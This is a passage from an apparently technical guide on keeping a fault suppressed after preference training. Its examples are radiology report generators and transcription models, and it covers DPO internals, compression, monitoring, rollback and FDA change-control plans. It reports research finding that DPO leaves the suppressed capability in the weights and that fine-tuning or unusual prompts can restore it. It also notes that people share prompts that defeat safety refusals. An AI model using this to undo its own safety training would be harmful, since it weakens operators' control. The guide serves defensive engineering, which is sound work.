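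The amount of testing should depend on what users can ask. A hospital whose report generator accepts only X-rays can focus its testing on reports. If the same model also answers typed questions from staff, the team should ask both the original and the retrained model several hundred of those questions, including some in which the user insists on a wrong answer and some that the model should refuse.

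## Keeping the failure suppressed after release

A model can pass every part of the release test and still be able to produce the old fault. If training made the fault rare without erasing that ability, an unusual input or a later change to the model could bring it back, so the team would need to keep checking for it. The best evidence on whether training erases the ability comes from research comparing the internals of models before and after DPO.

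### What DPO changes inside a model

The most detailed studies are about toxic text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Each layer of such a model reads a running list of numbers x, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons:

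$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron i has a key $k_i$, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation $m_i$. The function f leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Some values make swear words more likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues found 128 of these by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the stream, then picking the values whose directions were closest to the classifier's.

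DPO hardly changed these values or any other weights. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream x, which moved it away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons activated less.

After release, an unusual prompt can turn a suppressed neuron back on. In a toy example, a typical prompt gives $k \cdot x = 2$ for a toxic neuron, which makes its activation 1.95. An offset of −3 lowers the input to −1 and the activation to −0.16, so the neuron is practically off. A more unusual prompt that would have given 5 now gives 2, and the neuron is on again. Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text and leaves it in the weights. They confirmed this by deliberately restoring the behaviour.

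Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from changes in the toxic neurons. (Andrew Lee worked on both papers.) They used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the model before DPO to their average activations in the DPO-trained model. If those neurons explain the drop, patching them should reproduce it. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

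| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Share of drop from the 256 most toxic neurons | Share from four wider groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The four wider groups together contain every neuron whose change moved the model away from toxicity, slightly more than half of all neurons. The changes to the rest moved it slightly towards toxicity. Patching leaves those changes out, so it can reduce toxicity by more than DPO did.

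Yang and colleagues call the earlier explanation incomplete because it attributed the drop to a few quieter neurons. This is a little unfair, since the 2024 paper had already described an offset spread across many neurons. The explanations differ over what the offset does. In the 2024 paper it mainly silences a few toxic neurons, while Yang and colleagues find that it slightly adjusts nearly all neurons. The 256 neurons make up about 0.06% of Llama's neurons but account for 3% of the drop, so they matter more than their number suggests. They still account for only a small part of the drop in the larger models.

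Both accounts imply that the model keeps the ability to produce the failure. Yang and colleagues describe this ability as thinly masked and suspect that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could expose it. *MetaSteer* (2026) also treats DPO as roughly one fixed shift of the model's internal state, though that description is exact only at the token where two answers first differ.

### Is a narrow fault any different?

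Toxicity is a broad behaviour, and all of these were general models. A single fault in a domain-specific model might be easier to erase, but nobody seems to have examined the internals of such a model before and after DPO on one specific fault.

In the closest experiment, *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train ten models to avoid one word each, and ranked words along a direction in the models' activations that the paper interprets as value. The avoided word came last 21.9% of the time before training and 27.3% afterwards. In 50 other models trained to prefer a word, that word came first 15.2 percentage points more often on average after training. Training against a word therefore left its internal rank mostly unchanged, at least along this direction.

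Other researchers have looked for the neurons behind a narrower fault without using preference training, and the answers vary:

- **False statements.** *H-Neurons* (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that such neurons predict and influence the fault, but finds that they are samples from larger groups of correlated neurons. None appeared in the selections for all three question sets.
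- **Sycophancy.** *Perturbation Probing* (2026) traced it to about 10 neurons in a 2-billion-parameter model. In a 4-billion-parameter model, switching off 50 neurons cut it from 60% to 16.7%.
- **Repetition.** *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work in which switching off a small set of neurons greatly reduced it. In models that write protein sequences, *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) found it spread over many neurons.

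One study examined behaviour close to the radiology fault. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, broke the activations of MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model, into 16,384 features and had GPT-4o describe each one. GPT-4o described one feature as "Describing findings without comparison to prior images." Amplifying this feature removed every comparison from a sample report. "Lower" lung volumes became "low", and heart and lung outlines that had been "unchanged" became "unremarkable". The second edit can make the report wrong, because an unchanged outline may still be abnormal.

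That example was also one of the better ones. Across the features tested, amplification changed only the intended content in at most 11.3% of reports. MAIRA-2 evidently has some separate representation of comparison with earlier exams, but it is hard to adjust without changing the rest of the report.

There is too little evidence on narrow faults to tell whether training removes them or only makes them rare. Until that is known, an operator should assume it only makes them rare.

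### Inputs unlike the training cases

The offset in the toy example works only while inputs stay within a certain range. Outside that range the fix can weaken, as it did in Liu and colleagues' clinical summariser, where a large reduction in contradicted claims shrank to 9% on a later version of the hospital database.

The same visible failure can also have more than one cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that arose naturally after human-written text with loops induced by examples in the prompt. The model's confidence differed between the two, as did the attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) it relied on. A team that builds all its preference pairs from one kind of loop may not fix the other.

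Cardoso and colleagues add that small models tend to perform worse than large ones on unfamiliar inputs, such as languages with little training data. A hospital that buys a new X-ray machine or starts sending children's images should therefore run a few hundred of the new inputs through the model first. It should also count failures separately for each source, because a high failure rate on a source with few inputs barely changes the overall rate.

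### Later training for another purpose

Any later fine-tuning changes the weights that suppress the failure, and its loss has no term that penalizes the failure. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when users don't intend it. Ordinary SFT made one of Dharma-AI's transcription models loop five times as often, although nobody had suppressed looping in that model beforehand.

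The risk is more direct in radiology because most original reports mention an earlier exam. A hospital that updates its model on a year of new reports is therefore training it to mention earlier exams again.

The operator can run the detector over the new training data and correct or drop the examples that show the fault. It can also mix the old preference pairs into the new training, or repeat the preference stage at the end. Repeating the stage requires another round of release tests, but it is the safest choice when many of the new examples show the fault.

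A change made during preference training can persist through later training. The extra sycophancy that Olmo 3 acquired during DPO remained after reinforcement learning. This suggests that a fix can also last, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular fix will.

### A second fix on top of the first

Users will eventually report another fault, and the team will want to train that out too. If each fix acts roughly as a shift in the model's internal state, the shifts add up. Suppose the first fix moved the model 3 units away from its fault. The second moves it 4 units in a direction whose cosine with the first fault's direction is c, so it moves the model 4c units back towards that fault. The second fix leaves the first intact if c is 0, but undoes two-thirds of it if c is 0.5.

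The value of c is probably small for unrelated faults, but not for opposite ones. For example, if a hospital first trains its model to stop inventing comparisons, and later trains it to make more comparisons when an earlier exam is available, the second round of training works against the first.

The DPO loss offers little protection here, because using the once-fixed model as the reference keeps the new model close to it only on the prompts and answers in the second set of pairs.

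No published experiment seems to test two successive preference fixes in a domain-specific model. The cautious approach is to return to the model as it was before the first fix and train it on both sets of pairs together, so that one run targets both faults. If that takes too much compute, the team can add a sample of the first set to the second and measure both faults at every checkpoint.

### Compression and decoding settings

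Operators often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes whole layers or parts of each layer. They pruned Llama models, fine-tuned them on general instructions to restore lost knowledge, then counted the outputs dominated by repeated text.

| Model | Random sampling | Always the most probable token |
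|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts of each layer removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Standard quality measures stayed largely the same, so a team that checked only those would have missed the problem. The experiment shows that pruning and fine-tuning together can worsen a fault. It does not show how well an earlier fix would have survived, because the original model had received no fix for looping.

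A long loop requires the model to enter a repeating pattern and then stay in it at every step. Lee, Park and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability of a long loop:

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le R\,\rho^{\,n}$$

Here R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and n is the number of steps after which a loop counts as long. With R at 10% and n at 30, the bound is 2.1% when ρ is 0.95 and 7.4% when ρ is 0.99. Compression that makes the alternatives to repeating slightly less likely can therefore more than triple the bound.

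Training a pruned Llama-3.1-8B on another set of preference pairs cut looping from 7.3% to 2.2%. In each pair, the rejected answer was the pruned model's own loop, and the preferred answer was the unpruned model's continuation from just before the loop began. About 4,000 pairs worked nearly as well as all 12,000. If a failure returns after compression, an operator can do the same, using the uncompressed model with the fix to generate the preferred answers.

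The table also shows that a fault can return without any change to the weights. The original model looped 4.5 times as often when it always took the most probable token as when it sampled randomly. A change to a sampling setting therefore deserves the same test as a new model. A change of number format does too, because one compressed version of Dharma-AI's model looped far more often than the model had before its DPO training.

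### Why a narrow fault faces less pressure

Shallow suppression of a failure can be good enough when nobody is trying to defeat it. If one X-ray in 100,000 triggers a false comparison, the rate stays at one in 100,000, because radiologists have no reason to look for that X-ray. Safety refusals are different because people search for prompts that defeat them and share the ones that work. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a refusal and somebody publishes it, everyone who wants the forbidden answer can use it, and the success rate among those people may approach 100%.

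This reasoning fails in several situations. Inputs may come in batches, so a form that makes a transcription model loop may arrive 5,000 times from one client. High volume can also trigger rare failures without an attacker. At a million pages a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means ten failures a day, which is too many if one of them could injure someone. New training data can unintentionally make the failure more likely, as hospital reports do. And if some users want the behaviour, the operator should expect them to find ways to get it back.

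### Counting the failure in live traffic

The team can run its detector on live answers, but it should count failures in the model's first attempts. Cardoso and colleagues mention safeguards such as automatically retrying with another model or decoding method, and detecting repetition as the model generates text. These protect users, but they also hide a rising failure rate if the team checks only the answers users receive.

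How reliably a weekly failure count reveals a change depends on the number of reports. Suppose a hospital group generates 10,000 reports a week and 0.2% show the failure, an average of 20. If the alarm is set at 34 failures, chance alone would trigger it about once in seven years. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have an 85% chance of going off each week. A hospital with 1,000 reports a week would expect only two failures. An alarm set at eight would have a 5% chance of catching a doubling each week, so a small hospital has to add up its counts over months or regularly test the model on difficult inputs.

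These figures assume that somebody reads the flagged reports, since false alarms could easily hide 20 extra failures. That person should also check a small random sample of the unflagged reports, in case the model now produces the failure in a new wording.

When a radiologist deletes a false comparison before signing a report, the team also gets a confirmed failure and possibly a new preference pair. But the radiologist may have looked at an earlier exam that the model never received, so the team has to check the signed report before using it as the preferred answer.

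### A regression set and a way back

A regression set is a fixed collection of inputs that the team runs after every change, including a new prompt, an update to the software that runs the model, or a change in image processing. It should include inputs that used to cause the failure, inputs for which the suppressed words are correct, and inputs from ordinary work. If the model samples its answers at random, the team should run each input several times.

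The test set becomes less useful as the team uses it to choose between model versions, because the chosen version will fit those particular inputs. The team can refresh the set with new failures from live traffic and reserve some inputs for final tests.

If the failure returns, the quickest response is to restore the last good version. The team should therefore save everything that produced that version's answers, including the weights or adapter, the prompt template, the sampling settings and the compression format. Switching off a low-rank adapter is not enough, because that restores the original model and its fault. It also helps to decide in advance how many failures will trigger a rollback and who can order one, and to practise a rollback once.

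### Reusing the pairs on a new base model

Changing the base model discards the fix, but a team can reuse the preference pairs because they are only text. This is an advantage over editing particular neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), for instance, describes a method that trains only the neurons linked to sycophancy, and a team would have to find those neurons again in every new model.

The team should first train the new model for its task and measure the failure rate, since the failure may have disappeared or changed form. An old rejected answer that says "unchanged from the prior exam" teaches little to a model that now writes "stable since the last film", because the old answer is no longer close to what the model generates.

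The prompts and corrected facts remain useful for the new model. For each prompt, the team can sample an answer from that model. If the answer shows the fault, it becomes the rejected answer, and the editor can use the old correction to see what to change. If it doesn't, the team can drop the pair, provided the new model gives the old rejected answer a much lower probability than its own answers. The pairs that protect legitimate behaviour need the same check.

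Old pairs may still be useful as they are. Dharma-AI trained five models on pairs built from the outputs of only four, so at least one model learned entirely from other models' answers, and looping fell in all five. A trial run with the old pairs takes little effort and gives the team a baseline for judging the new ones.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from medical device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. A model that drafts reports from X-rays would therefore normally count as a medical device. If it was cleared through the usual route, known as a 510(k), the manufacturer needs to make a new submission before releasing a retrained version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

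Under 2017 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a software change made solely to return a device to its cleared specification probably needs no new submission. Preference training rarely fits that description, because it may alter every report the model writes.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, also lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. The agency explains what reviewers look for in its non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

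| Part of the plan | What it covers | For a fix by preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retraining to lower the rate of references to missing exams |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, performance tests and release of updates | How the team builds pairs, the release test with its margins, and monitoring |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and how changes affect one another | Missed findings, lost comparisons and the effect on earlier fixes |

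Under the guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan to reduce one named fault, with a fixed test and a fixed limit on lost accuracy, fits this much better than a plan to "correct future errors by preference training", which would probably be too vague. The device must also stay within its intended use, so the plan couldn't cover retraining a chest X-ray model to report on CT scans.

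The main limitation is that the FDA has to authorise the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. If users discover a fault after release that no plan covers, the manufacturer has to assess whether the fix is a significant change, as it would without a plan. A manufacturer that already knows its model's recurring faults therefore has good reason to name them in the first submission. If a retrained version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and keep the current version in use.
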